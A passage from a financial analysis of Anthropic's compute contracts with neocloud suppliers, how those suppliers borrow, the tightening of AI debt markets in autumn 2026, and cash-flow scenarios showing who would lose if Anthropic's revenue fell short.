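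| Customer's advance payment, as a share of GPU cost | About a third | 45–55% |

The rate for the Microsoft contract includes fees and is 6.0% without them. If the 9.0% rate also excludes fees, the gap is three percentage points rather than two.

The advance payments matter more than the interest. Suppose a neocloud needs $1 billion of GPUs and borrows whatever its customer doesn't pay in advance. With Microsoft as the customer, it borrows about $667 million and pays $47 million of interest in the first year. With a weaker customer, it borrows about $500 million at 9% and pays $45 million. The interest is about the same, but the weaker customer pays $167 million more before receiving anything.

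If Anthropic makes payments like these, it would be lending to the neocloud, so part of the credit would run in the opposite direction from Nimani's claim. Anthropic would be using money it has mostly raised from shareholders, and it could lose its advance if the neocloud failed before delivering. After its public offering, Anthropic can afford to make such advances on a large scale.

### Anthropic's contracts with four neoclouds

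Anthropic has signed, or reportedly signed, contracts worth $96.8 billion with four neoclouds. The server costs in the table are estimates based on IREN's purchase of servers for Microsoft, which came to $29.0 million per megawatt.

| Supplier | Value and length | Capacity | Estimated cost of servers | Known financing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nscale | About $45 billion over six years | 460 megawatts in West Virginia, from late 2027 | $8–13 billion | $900 million credit line, not specific to this site |
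| Lambda | $35 billion over six years | About 350 megawatts in Texas | $6–10 billion | Talks to raise up to $3 billion for the whole company |
| Volta Infra | $10 billion over six years | 133 megawatts in Norway | $2–4 billion | $1.3 billion letter of credit |
| CoreWeave | About $6.8 billion over several years | — | — | — |

The top of each estimate applies if the capacity is IT power, the power that reaches the servers. The bottom applies if it is the power of the whole site, including cooling. At IREN, the whole site's power is 1.6 times the IT power. Anthropic's suppliers will mostly buy newer chips than IREN did, so the real costs are probably near the top of each estimate or above it.

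#### Nscale

Nscale's contract should bring in about $7.5 billion a year. Less than two years of payments would cover even the higher estimate of the servers' cost, though Nscale also has to pay for power, staff, interest and space. Lenders should therefore find the contract attractive if they trust Anthropic to keep paying.

Nscale's known loans fall far short of the estimated cost. It borrowed $1.4 billion against GPUs in February 2026, but that money is for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. In July it closed a $900 million revolving credit facility with 12 banks, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* as flexible funding for its data centers. Even if Nscale spent the full $900 million on servers for Anthropic, the facility would cover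 only 7–11% of the estimated cost.

That leaves Nscale needing about $7–12 billion from its shareholders, Anthropic's advance payments or new loans. This gap isn't alarming yet, because the capacity is due from late 2027 and lenders usually pay out as clusters start. But Nscale will have to borrow on whatever terms lenders offer in 2027, while the price Anthropic pays was presumably fixed when the two companies signed in August.

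#### Lambda, and the $35 billion commitment of early September

The $35 billion commitment that newspapers reported in early September is Anthropic's contract with Lambda. *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the contract lasts six years, but both the length and the amount come from one anonymous source. The contract is separate from the June chip deal, which was also worth about $35 billion but pays for TPUs. Kahn's count from the October prospectus supports the amount, because it leaves about $85 billion for suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda, and those two companies' contracts total $80 billion.

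Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute*, argued on 2 September that Anthropic hadn't raised the money for the deal, and quoted the strategist Neil Campling as saying that the company would probably need a public offering. The concern was reasonable then, but in November Anthropic raised more than three times the contract's value by selling shares. However, it has many other commitments to meet with that money.

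Lambda has a larger funding gap than Anthropic. Its August and October loans are for customers with investment-grade ratings, which rules out Anthropic. *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Lambda has been in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more. If Lambda spent all $3 billion on servers for Anthropic, the money would cover 30% to 47% of the estimated cost.

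金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026) cites an earlier report that Nvidia would hold the lease on Hut 8's Texas data center. Hut 8's lenders could then rely on Nvidia to pay the rent on the building, while anyone who lent to Lambda for the chips would rely on Anthropic. Nvidia is also supplying the chips and would be paid for them soon after accepting the risk on the building.

#### CoreWeave

CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic in April 2026, which press reports valued at about $6.8 billion. In July, capefearadvisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings, so those filings can't show which loan, if any, pays for Anthropic's chips.

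CoreWeave's $2.6 billion August loan pays for equipment for several customers. Their contracts last about three years on average, while the loan lasts about five, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). Anthropic could be one of those customers, but CoreWeave hasn't linked the loan to it. On 30 November, Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) reported another loan that relies only on a contract with Meta.

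#### Volta Infra

The evidence for the Volta Infra deal is the weakest of the four. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer in August, but Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters confirmed the agreement but could not verify the customer's identity. Park gives the terms in the same article that repeated the unsupported $71 billion figure, so they may be unreliable.

Volta Infra was seven months old at the time. According to Park, JPMorgan supplied a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if a particular party doesn't. Park describes it as moving risk away from the startup. The letter pays out only if someone defaults, so Volta Infra still has to raise the whole $2–4 billion for servers.

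The $1.3 billion letter of credit could protect either side. If it covers Anthropic's payments, it would replace about nine months of them, which would help Volta Infra borrow. If it covers Volta Infra's obligations, it would protect Anthropic's advance payments in case the data center never opens. Park's description fits the second possibility slightly better, but the first is still plausible because Volta Infra is a young company and needs lenders as much as it needs a customer's trust.

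### SpaceX rents out clusters it already has

SpaceX built its Colossus data centers to train its own Grok models, and didn't need a contract with Anthropic to do so. In May 2026 it agreed to rent part of Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's share prospectus.

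The first agreement was worth up to about $45 billion, and later extensions raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Once the fixed periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only three months of payments at a time, which is about $9.3 billion at the full rate.

A neocloud could hardly borrow to build on those terms, but if Anthropic leaves, SpaceX can train its own models on the chips or offer them to Google, which already rents from it. SpaceX can also give notice. It says in its prospectus that it may use its computing for its own products, so Anthropic could lose a large amount of capacity within three months if SpaceX, a competitor, wants it back.

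SpaceX is borrowing $40 billion for its next GPUs, which Elon Musk expects in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. The lenders presumably rely on SpaceX as a whole to repay them, since a contract with a 90-day exit could support only a fraction of that debt.

### Price by length of commitment

Neoclouds charge much more for short contracts than for long ones. Cape Fear Advisors collected prices from companies' disclosures in October 2026. The table lists them with prices for Anthropic's three contracts with a known capacity, calculated by dividing each contract's value by its length and its megawatts.

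| Contract | How long the customer has to pay | Price per megawatt per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 | 3–6 months | About $40 million |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and with Google | 90 days' notice after a fixed period | $22–50 million (estimate by the bank HSBC) |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million |
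| Lambda with Anthropic | 6 years | $16.7 million |
| Nscale with Anthropic | 6 years | $16.3 million |
| Nscale's average | 5 years or more | $13.5 million |
| Volta Infra, reportedly with Anthropic | 6 years | $12.5 million |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million |

Anthropic has paid high prices for short contracts too, which contributed to its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

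The three IREN prices are per megawatt of IT power, but it is unclear whether the megawatts in Anthropic's contracts also count only IT power. If Nscale's 460 megawatts include cooling and other uses, and these take the same share of power as at IREN, Anthropic is paying about $26 million per megawatt of IT power. That would be more than IREN's minimum price for a three-year contract, so Anthropic would be getting no discount for committing for twice as long.

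Prices also differ for reasons other than contract length. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google have the same exit terms, but Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Google pays about $11.46 an hour for each GPU and Anthropic $5.27. Google may be getting newer chips. Prices also depend on when a contract is signed. CoreWeave told investors that it had raised prices by about 25% in July. A longer commitment doesn't always earn a discount, since CoreWeave renewed a contract for older chips for three years on terms typical of one-year contracts.

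Nscale charges Anthropic $6.6 million a year more per megawatt than IREN charges Microsoft, and the difference in the two customers' credit explains little of that gap. If a neocloud borrows $35 million per megawatt and repays it in five equal yearly installments, it pays about $460,000 a year more at 9% interest than at 7%. That is about 7% of the gap. The rest probably reflects tighter supply, newer chips and a larger profit for taking a risk on Anthropic.

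### Why lenders prefer the cheaper contract

A lender to a neocloud earns the same interest whether GPU prices double or stay flat, but it can lose its principal if they collapse. The lender therefore cares most about the worst plausible outcome, while the neocloud's shareholders also care about how much they could gain if things go well.

Suppose a neocloud borrows $35 million at 7% for one megawatt of GPU capacity and owes its lenders about $8.5 million a year for five years. Running the megawatt costs another $3 million a year, a figure invented for this example. The neocloud can rent the megawatt out for five years at $16 million a year, or for six months at a rate of $40 million a year and then look for another customer.

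| Over five years | Five-year contract | Short contracts, prices hold | Short contract, then prices fall to $6 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $80 million | $200 million | $47 million |
| Left after running costs | $65 million | $185 million | $32 million |
| Owed to lenders | $42.7 million | $42.7 million | $42.7 million |
| Left for the neocloud, or shortfall | $22.3 million | $142.3 million | Shortfall of $10.7 million |

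The neocloud's shareholders might reasonably choose the short contracts, which could earn them more than six times as much. The lenders get $42.7 million in either of the first two outcomes and lose money only in the third. Repaying some of the loan early from the first six months' revenue would reduce the shortfall but not eliminate it.

Lenders could still finance a cluster with a short contract by lending less. Six months at the high price leaves $18.5 million after running costs, so a loan of about $17 million would be fairly safe even if no other customer came. But the neocloud would have to raise more than half the money for the servers and building from other sources, and a young company usually can't do that for hundreds of megawatts.

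Cape Fear Advisors argues that builders who accept a lower price get cheaper loans in return. IREN did get a lower interest rate for the Microsoft contract, but the saving is far too small to justify accepting $9.7 million per megawatt a year instead of more than $20 million. Microsoft's payments over five years come to $48.3 million per megawatt, just above IREN's building cost of $43–45 million before power, staff and interest. The larger benefit of a long contract is that it lets a builder borrow enough to build at all and keep the site if prices fall.

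Some lenders will accept part of the price risk. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion August loan runs for about two years after the average contract ends. If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly installments at 8% interest, it would still owe about $1.2 billion after three years, and would have to renew its contracts or rent the chips to someone else to repay the rest.

Nvidia also protects lenders by promising to pay for part of a data center's capacity, whether or not Nvidia needs it, in exchange for a share of the rental revenue, according to Ehsan. Cape Fear Advisors puts these commitments at $36 billion as of late July. A neocloud can sell the capacity to other customers when prices are high and fall back on Nvidia when they are low, so its lenders can count on it having a minimum income even without a long contract from a lab. Like Broadcom, Nvidia would probably have to pay just when its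 own chip sales were falling.

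## What lenders charged, and how borrowing tightened in autumn 2026

The companies that build for Anthropic borrow at very different rates. In June 2026, investors accepted 5.75% on chip debt that Broadcom had guaranteed. By November, they wanted more than 16% to hold CoreWeave bonds with no guarantor or collateral.

Some of these rates are coupons and others are yields. The coupon is the interest a borrower pays on a bond's face value, and it normally stays fixed. The yield is the annual return to an investor who buys at today's price and holds the bond until it is repaid. On 14 October CoreWeave's 9.75% bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer who pays $81 collects $9.75 a year, or about 12%, and gains another $19 when the bond is repaid, which lifts the yield above 15%. CoreWeave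 still pays 9.75% on those bonds, so its costs rise only when it sells new ones.

### Rates along the chain

*The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) gives yields for the highest-rated data-center bonds, which the table uses in place of a large cloud company's own bonds. The rates for the landlord Applied Digital come from *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). CoreWeave's November yield is a CNBC figure cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

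| Debt | Date | Rate | Who stands behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated data-center bonds | Early 2026 | Yield below 5% | Probably large cloud companies, as tenants |
| Top-rated data-center bonds | November 2026 | Yield near 7% | Probably large cloud companies, as tenants |
| Senior notes for Anthropic's chips | June 2026 | 5.75% | Anthropic, then Broadcom |
| Junior notes for the same chips | June 2026 | 8.5% | Anthropic |
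| TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bonds | October 2025 | 7.75% coupon | Fluidstack, then Google |
| Applied Digital's bonds | November 2025 | About 10% | CoreWeave |
| Applied Digital's bonds | June 2026 | 7% | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | April 2026 | 9.75% coupon | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 14 October 2026 | Yield above 15% | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 6 November 2026 | Yield above 16% | CoreWeave |

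The TeraWulf bonds date from 2025 because its Kentucky bonds had no price yet in early December.

The gaps mostly reflect how likely a default is and how much lenders would lose in one, but they also depend on when the money was borrowed. On 14 October the US government was paying about 5.19% to borrow for ten years, more than the safest data-center bonds had yielded in January. A company that borrowed at 7% in November was paying less than two percentage points above the government's October rate.

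Lenders also charge for the risk of lending against unfinished buildings. Morgan Stanley's analysts attribute most of the movement in secured data-center bonds to construction risk, such as late permits, missing power and uncertain leases, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Bonds on sites already running moved much less.

### What a guarantee saves on $1 billion

The difference in interest between the senior and junior notes in Anthropic's June chip deal is $27.5 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Broadcom's guarantee could be saving at most that much.

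Two landlords' bonds from late 2025 allow a second estimate of how much a guarantee lowers borrowing costs. TeraWulf sold its bonds with Google's backstop a month before Applied Digital sold bonds with no known outside guarantor. Applied Digital's coupon was 9.25%, according to *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option* (Sirois, 2026). That fits Stan's 10% yield if investors paid about 97 cents on the dollar for a five-year bond. TeraWulf's coupon was 1.5 points lower, which saves $15 million a year on $1 billion. If TeraWulf sold its bonds at face value, the gap in yields was about 2.25 points, or $22.5 million a year. The guarantee may account for only part of the gap, because the landlords and tenants differed in other ways. TeraWulf also paid for Google's support with warrants, which turned out to be worth far more than the interest it saved.

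*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $80 million a year on $1 billion. That is the difference in interest between a company that borrows at 7% and one that borrows at 15%, so it includes the effect of collateral, better customers and the October sell-off.

### Applied Digital and its tenant

Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% in June, three percentage points less than it had paid in November, a difference of about $48 million a year in interest. The known tenant is CoreWeave, which S&P rates in the B category, well below investment grade, so this is not a good example of a strong tenant lowering a landlord's rate.

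The difference between the two sales mainly reflected a change in investors' opinion of CoreWeave, along with their general appetite for AI debt, which peaked in June. CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Applied Digital paid about 2.7 percentage points less than CoreWeave, its tenant. Applied Digital's lenders can seize a building if CoreWeave stops paying rent, while CoreWeave's bondholders have no such claim.

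Sirois reports that Applied Digital has let three other campuses to a single large, investment-grade cloud company, which it has not named. The 7% bonds are not evidence of how lenders value that tenant's rent. They are also not evidence about lending in the autumn, since on 24 November Sirois still described them as Applied Digital's latest notes.

CoreWeave's own debt is a better example. Rike and Buchanan write that 96% of it costs about 7%, because most of the customers behind it have top credit ratings. That share must be too high, because CoreWeave's April bonds alone, which fall outside it, came to $2.75 billion, or 5.5% of its debt even on the largest estimate, $50 billion. But lenders do charge CoreWeave far less when they can collect from Microsoft or Meta.

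### From $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September

In mid-October, Mills reported for Axios (*Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, 2026) that global AI debt issuance had fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, crediting the Financial Times. The same figures appear in the Morgan Stanley report that 高 summarizes, so the bank is probably the original source.

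The 80% fall is measured from June, the year's busiest month, to the second-quietest. AI companies borrowed $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $52 billion a month, which is more than twice the $216 billion they borrowed in all of 2025. If Morgan Stanley counted the notes for Anthropic's June chip deal, they made up about 30% of June's borrowing.

Lenders still financed riskier companies in September. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds, and the data-center operator Crusoe borrowed about $500 million. No AI company sold investment-grade bonds in the United States that month, although Amazon raised £4.25 billion in sterling. Morgan Stanley's explanation is that the big cloud companies had done most of their borrowing early in the year, that permits and local politics were holding up new sites, and that higher interest rates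 had forced some projects to renegotiate.

The bank called September a pause, not a retreat, and expected more borrowing in the fourth quarter. It has a reason to be optimistic because it earns fees from arranging such debt, including Anthropic's $63 billion chip deal, but later figures mostly support its view. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 27 October that corporate bond sales had passed their pandemic-era record. By late November, one market estimate put AI debt issuance for the year at $599 billion (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). If that estimate uses a similar definition to Morgan Stanley's, companies borrowed about $133 billion in October and November, faster than their average for the first nine months.

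The US Federal Reserve gives a higher figure, more than $680 billion by October. The Fed counts public deals and 144A securities but leaves out some other private placements, so the difference between the two totals is not meaningful.

### CoreWeave's bonds

Using prices from the trading platform Tradeweb, Phillips and Peck (2026) reported the 15% yield in the Axios article *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* on 15 October. MarketWatch found a similar yield for the April bonds using data from another provider, BondCliQ. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on 14 October. An unexpectedly high inflation figure had pushed up government bond yields that morning, but Phillips and Peck could not attribute the sell-off to any single cause.

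It also became more expensive to insure CoreWeave's debt with credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Five years of cover cost about 5.5% of the insured sum per year at the end of June and 8.8% on 12 October. The price reached about 12% later that week, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

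The New York Times, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, wrote that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. The swaps' price of 12% a year implies a similar chance, 63%, of default within five years, under the usual assumption that bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default. Sellers of the swaps also charge for taking the risk, so the chance of default they expect is lower.

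The main worry is that CoreWeave leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents out the computing for much shorter periods. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes act "irrationally", and the company said its contracts more than cover its debts. Its shares recovered, helped by support from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but its bonds did not. On 6 November its bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16%.

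Replacing the April bonds at 15% would cost CoreWeave about $144 million more a year, which is manageable for a company whose net interest bill was $846 million in one quarter. New borrowing is the bigger problem, because CoreWeave plans to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and few contracts would leave a profit after interest at 15%.

### Which borrowers were shut out

In the middle of October, the average high-yield bond yielded 8.41%, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's yield was nearly twice that. The average high-yield company paid 3.16 percentage points more than the government. For companies rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, the gap had widened from 9.04 points in May to 12.67. CoreWeave is rated above CCC, but its bonds traded like those of CCC-rated companies.

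Investment-grade companies were little affected, apart from the general rise in interest rates. According to Yicai's account of the Fed's November stability report, the extra yield on their bonds had hardly changed, and companies' borrowing spreads were still below their long-run median.

Some borrowers failed to get money on acceptable terms. Banks including Santander and Jefferies struggled to sell about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data center in New Mexico. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that traders quoted the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, and cites construction delays, Oracle's growing debt and doubts about the site's power supply. Banks have less room to make new loans when they can't sell existing ones. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. Two data-center companies, Firmus and SB Energy, put their share sales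 on hold.

So large cloud companies could still borrow, but lenders offered little or no unsecured debt to heavily indebted neoclouds and little or no funding for sites with doubtful power or permits. Other borrowers could mostly still get money by paying more or offering better security. "There is still a price," James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters about projects further from completion. Even CoreWeave returned to the market in late November, offering lenders $4.3 billion of debt secured on a contract with Meta.

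### Projects that serve Anthropic

Lenders committed the $63 billion for Anthropic's largest chip deal on 26 October, twelve days after CoreWeave's shares fell sharply. Nobody has published the interest rates.

TeraWulf's $5 billion of Kentucky bonds will give the first public evidence of what a landlord to Anthropic must pay to borrow after the sell-off. TeraWulf has pushed back its opening dates slightly, though it has not blamed financing. The Nexus campus in Texas is more exposed to the change in rates because it still has to replace a $14 billion bridge loan from the summer with longer-term debt. Each extra percentage point would add $140 million to its annual interest bill.

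Nscale looks the most fragile of Anthropic's suppliers. Parekh reports that Anthropic can walk away from its $45 billion contract with Nscale if the West Virginia project slips, so a construction delay could leave the project's lenders without that customer. Lenders had become more nervous about this risk. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, against nearly 500,000 planned. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contracts, and in October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out as the anchor customer for Nscale's first British data center. Nscale said that its relationship with Microsoft was unchanged. It planned to raise up to $3 billion by selling shares, which would cover less than half of the likely funding gap for Anthropic's servers.

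### Who holds the debt

No public source breaks down all AI debt by owner. The broadest figure is the Fed's finding that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI financing, reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But this covers large technology companies, private credit vehicles and utilities as well as data-center developers, so much of it is probably safe lending to companies such as Microsoft.

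*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) lists several individual deals, which give a better idea of the other holders.

| Type of holder | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Bond funds | Pimco's funds bought about $28 billion of debt for a Meta and an Oracle data center |
| Private credit funds | Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle joined a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave |
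| Pension money | CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager, joined the same loan |
| Mutual funds | A Fidelity fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August |
| Insurers | Apollo's insurer Athene bought notes for Anthropic's chips |

Pimco had sold about half of its holdings by late October, before prices fell further. Its sales moved the risk to other investors without reducing it. Lending by private credit funds is the hardest to measure because they rarely publish their loans. The investment firm Carlyle thinks such funds could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, and advises lenders to limit how much they put into it before the build-out speeds up further.

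### Warnings from central banks

In its assessment published on 13 November, the Fed compared the build-out with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. AI borrowing had grown from under 6% of American non-financial companies' investment-grade bond sales in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

The Fed's main concern was commitments that don't count as debt. Seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt in the middle of 2026, and about $3 trillion of future leases, guarantees and contracts, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Most of the $3 trillion is not discounted to present value, so it can't be compared directly with the debt. The Fed also said that trouble at small companies could spread to large ones through chip makers that guarantee the resale value of their products. It expects that losses could fall on mutual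 funds, pension funds, insurers, private credit funds and banks if the boom reverses. It still considered the banks sound, with capital near record levels.

The Bank of England put the big cloud companies' potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion. It warned that special-purpose vehicles and circular financing can hide who bears the risk, since one company may be an investor, a customer and a supplier in the same deal.

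The European Central Bank warned in November that AI debt links parts of the financial system that look separate. If confidence falls, several kinds of investment could lose value at once, and borrowing for new projects would become harder. Schmedders adds that this could happen without a default. When S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating, it did the same for the vehicles behind two of Meta's data centers. Likewise, the senior notes for Anthropic's chips could lose value if a rating agency downgraded Broadcom, even if Anthropic paid its rent on time.

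## Who loses if Anthropic's revenue falls short

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, according to Rijo, or about $67.8 billion a year. Its commitments for the twelve months after 30 September 2026 are $70.7 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would owe its suppliers and landlords $2.9 billion more than its customers paid, not counting employees' pay.

Anthropic may still have enough money for next year. Revenue rose throughout the third quarter, so by September it was probably above the quarter's average. Anthropic also has about $230 billion of cash and can end some of its contracts. But it expects its growth rate "to decline over time", according to the prospectus quoted by Kahn, so whether it runs out of money depends on how quickly growth slows.

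### Three cases

Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion, and the non-cash donation charges another $2.0 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion, a third of revenue, included staff and the cloud companies' sales fees.

The three cases below assume that these other costs stay at a third of revenue, leaving two-thirds for compute. They start with $230 billion of cash and ignore taxes, interest and new share sales. They spread the $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and December 2030 evenly, although the bills will probably rise over that period. They also assume that if revenue outgrows the existing contracts, Anthropic buys extra compute until its compute spending reaches half of revenue.

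| | Flat revenue | Moderate growth | Fast growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth per year | None | 30% | 60% |
| Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | $67.8 billion | $88.2 billion | $108.5 billion |
| Cash gained or used in that year | −$25.5 billion | −$11.9 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| Revenue in 2030 | $67.8 billion | $208 billion | $511 billion |
| Cash at the end of 2030 | $29 billion short | $182 billion | $380 billion |

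With flat revenue, Anthropic runs out of cash around August 2030. Mowshowitz also counts short-term investments, which would add about $19 billion and reduce the shortage at the end of 2030 to about $11 billion. With moderate growth, Anthropic uses about $71 billion of its savings by September 2029 and then starts to rebuild them. With fast growth, revenue roughly covers the bills as they fall due. Growth of 60% a year would still be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone.

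If revenue halved immediately and other costs fell with it, the cash would run out around September 2029, only eleven months sooner than if revenue stayed flat. The rise in Anthropic's bills from late 2027 therefore matters more than the exact level of its revenue.

These cases leave out new long-term contracts, apart from the extra compute that growth requires. Anthropic's commitments grew from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $900.9 billion in November 2026, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more compute. Suppose revenue grows by 60% a year until September 2028, and by then Anthropic has signed firm contracts for all the compute in the fast-growth case. If revenue then stops growing, at about $174 billion a year, Anthropic has about $41 billion of cash left at the end of 2030. It uses that up within about two months, so two years of fast growth would have postponed the problem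 by about half a year.

Shareholders can lose a great deal even if every lender gets paid. Before the public offering, PitchBook estimated that a valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40–50%. Revenue in the moderate-growth case reaches only $208 billion. The public offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP, so investors who bought then are probably counting on revenue above PitchBook's range.

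### How a shortfall might start

Companies might decide that AI in general costs too much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that the consultancy Bain had concluded from a survey of nearly 1,000 companies that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly in the following quarter, so its customers as a group had not cut back.

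Anthropic could also lose customers to a competitor. Mowshowitz links its slower growth in the third quarter to a "rough patch" in how useful its models were compared with competitors', and expects that growth picked up again in the fourth quarter.

Cuts to token prices are another risk, and Kahn reports that the prospectus includes a warning about them. When compute contracts are take-or-pay, a 20% price cut would cost Anthropic as much as a 20% fall in usage, because either would reduce revenue by a fifth without changing the minimum payments.

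How much creditors lose depends heavily on why revenue falls short. If Anthropic's customers move to OpenAI or Google, those companies will need more chips and buildings, and may take over Anthropic's. If companies spend less on AI in general, landlords and guarantors will have to find new tenants when other AI companies also have spare capacity.

### From cancelled contracts to default

SpaceX would probably lose business first, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Leaving would save Anthropic $3.1 billion a month at the full rate, so ten months of savings would cover the $29 billion shortage in the flat case, but only if the totals in the prospectus include the SpaceX payments, which is unclear. Anthropic could also cancel any capacity that Microsoft had not delivered, and could reportedly leave Nscale if its West Virginia site is late.

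Anthropic would next look for more money. It could sell shares, but at a much lower price if its growth had stalled. Part of Google's remaining $10 billion depends on revenue targets that Anthropic would probably miss. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes could cover the whole shortage in the flat case, but Broadcom would then be waiting for money that Anthropic would otherwise have paid as rent.

Some bills would continue whatever Anthropic did. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. Chip rent will add about $32 billion a year, excluding interest, once all of its signed Broadcom-related leases have begun. The total is about $66 billion a year, but if revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would have only $45 billion a year for compute. Even if it dropped every other supplier, it would need about $21 billion a year from savings, and more to cover the rent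 on its buildings.

Anthropic's savings could cover a gap of that size for years, so an early default is likely only if its revenue falls steeply, it takes on many more commitments, or it breaks some other promise in a contract.

A default on one of Anthropic's contracts could then affect its others. Missing a chip payment could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes. Bank credit agreements usually have a cross-default clause, which lets the bank treat a default on another large debt as a default on its own loan. If Anthropic's reported $15 billion credit line has this clause, a single missed payment could cut off most of its $57 billion of credit from Broadcom and the banks.

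Anthropic would have a strong reason to keep paying the cloud companies for as long as possible, because if Amazon or Google suspended its service, it couldn't serve many of its customers and its revenue would fall further. It could more easily do without the racks it uses for training, although losing them would weaken its future models.

Broadcom would have to pay any missed rent on the chips, or take over the lease, as soon as the lenders' grace period ended. Google would pay the rent on the buildings it supports.

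Google's Kentucky backstop protects the landlord's lenders better if Anthropic's trouble comes early, because it ends once Anthropic has earned a strong investment-grade rating. If revenue stalled soon, Anthropic would probably never get that rating, and the lenders would keep Google's protection. If Anthropic instead did well until 2029 and then collapsed, the backstop would already have ended. This assumes that TeraWulf has finished the buildings and the backstop has begun by the time the trouble starts.

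Some creditors would have no guarantor. Broadcom does not support the $4.5 billion of junior notes in the June chip deal or about $19.5 billion of the October deal, so investors in that debt would depend on the resale price of used chips. Lenders who financed a neocloud's servers against a contract with Anthropic would also depend on resale prices, unless another customer took over the capacity.

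Amazon's remaining convertible notes, with $5.2 billion of principal, have no known guarantor either. But Amazon could deduct any unpaid principal from what it owes Anthropic for Claude sales.

### Who is exposed, and to what

The amounts in the table can't be added together. Some are future sales rather than money already spent, and others count the same dollar twice. For example, if Broadcom pays a senior lender, Broadcom bears the loss instead of the lender.

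| Party | What it could lose | Amount | What could reduce the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | Money it pays under guarantees; notes; shares | Up to $72.5 billion; up to $42 billion; $1.0 billion | Taking over the racks or selling them |
| Google | Shares; future cloud sales; money it pays under building guarantees | About $200 billion; at least $121.3 billion; part of $48.0 billion | Using the TPUs and buildings itself |
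| Amazon | Shares and notes; future cloud sales | About $289 billion; at least $110.0 billion | Renting the capacity to others |
| Landlords | Rent | About $19 billion over twenty years for TeraWulf | Google's backstops; new tenants |
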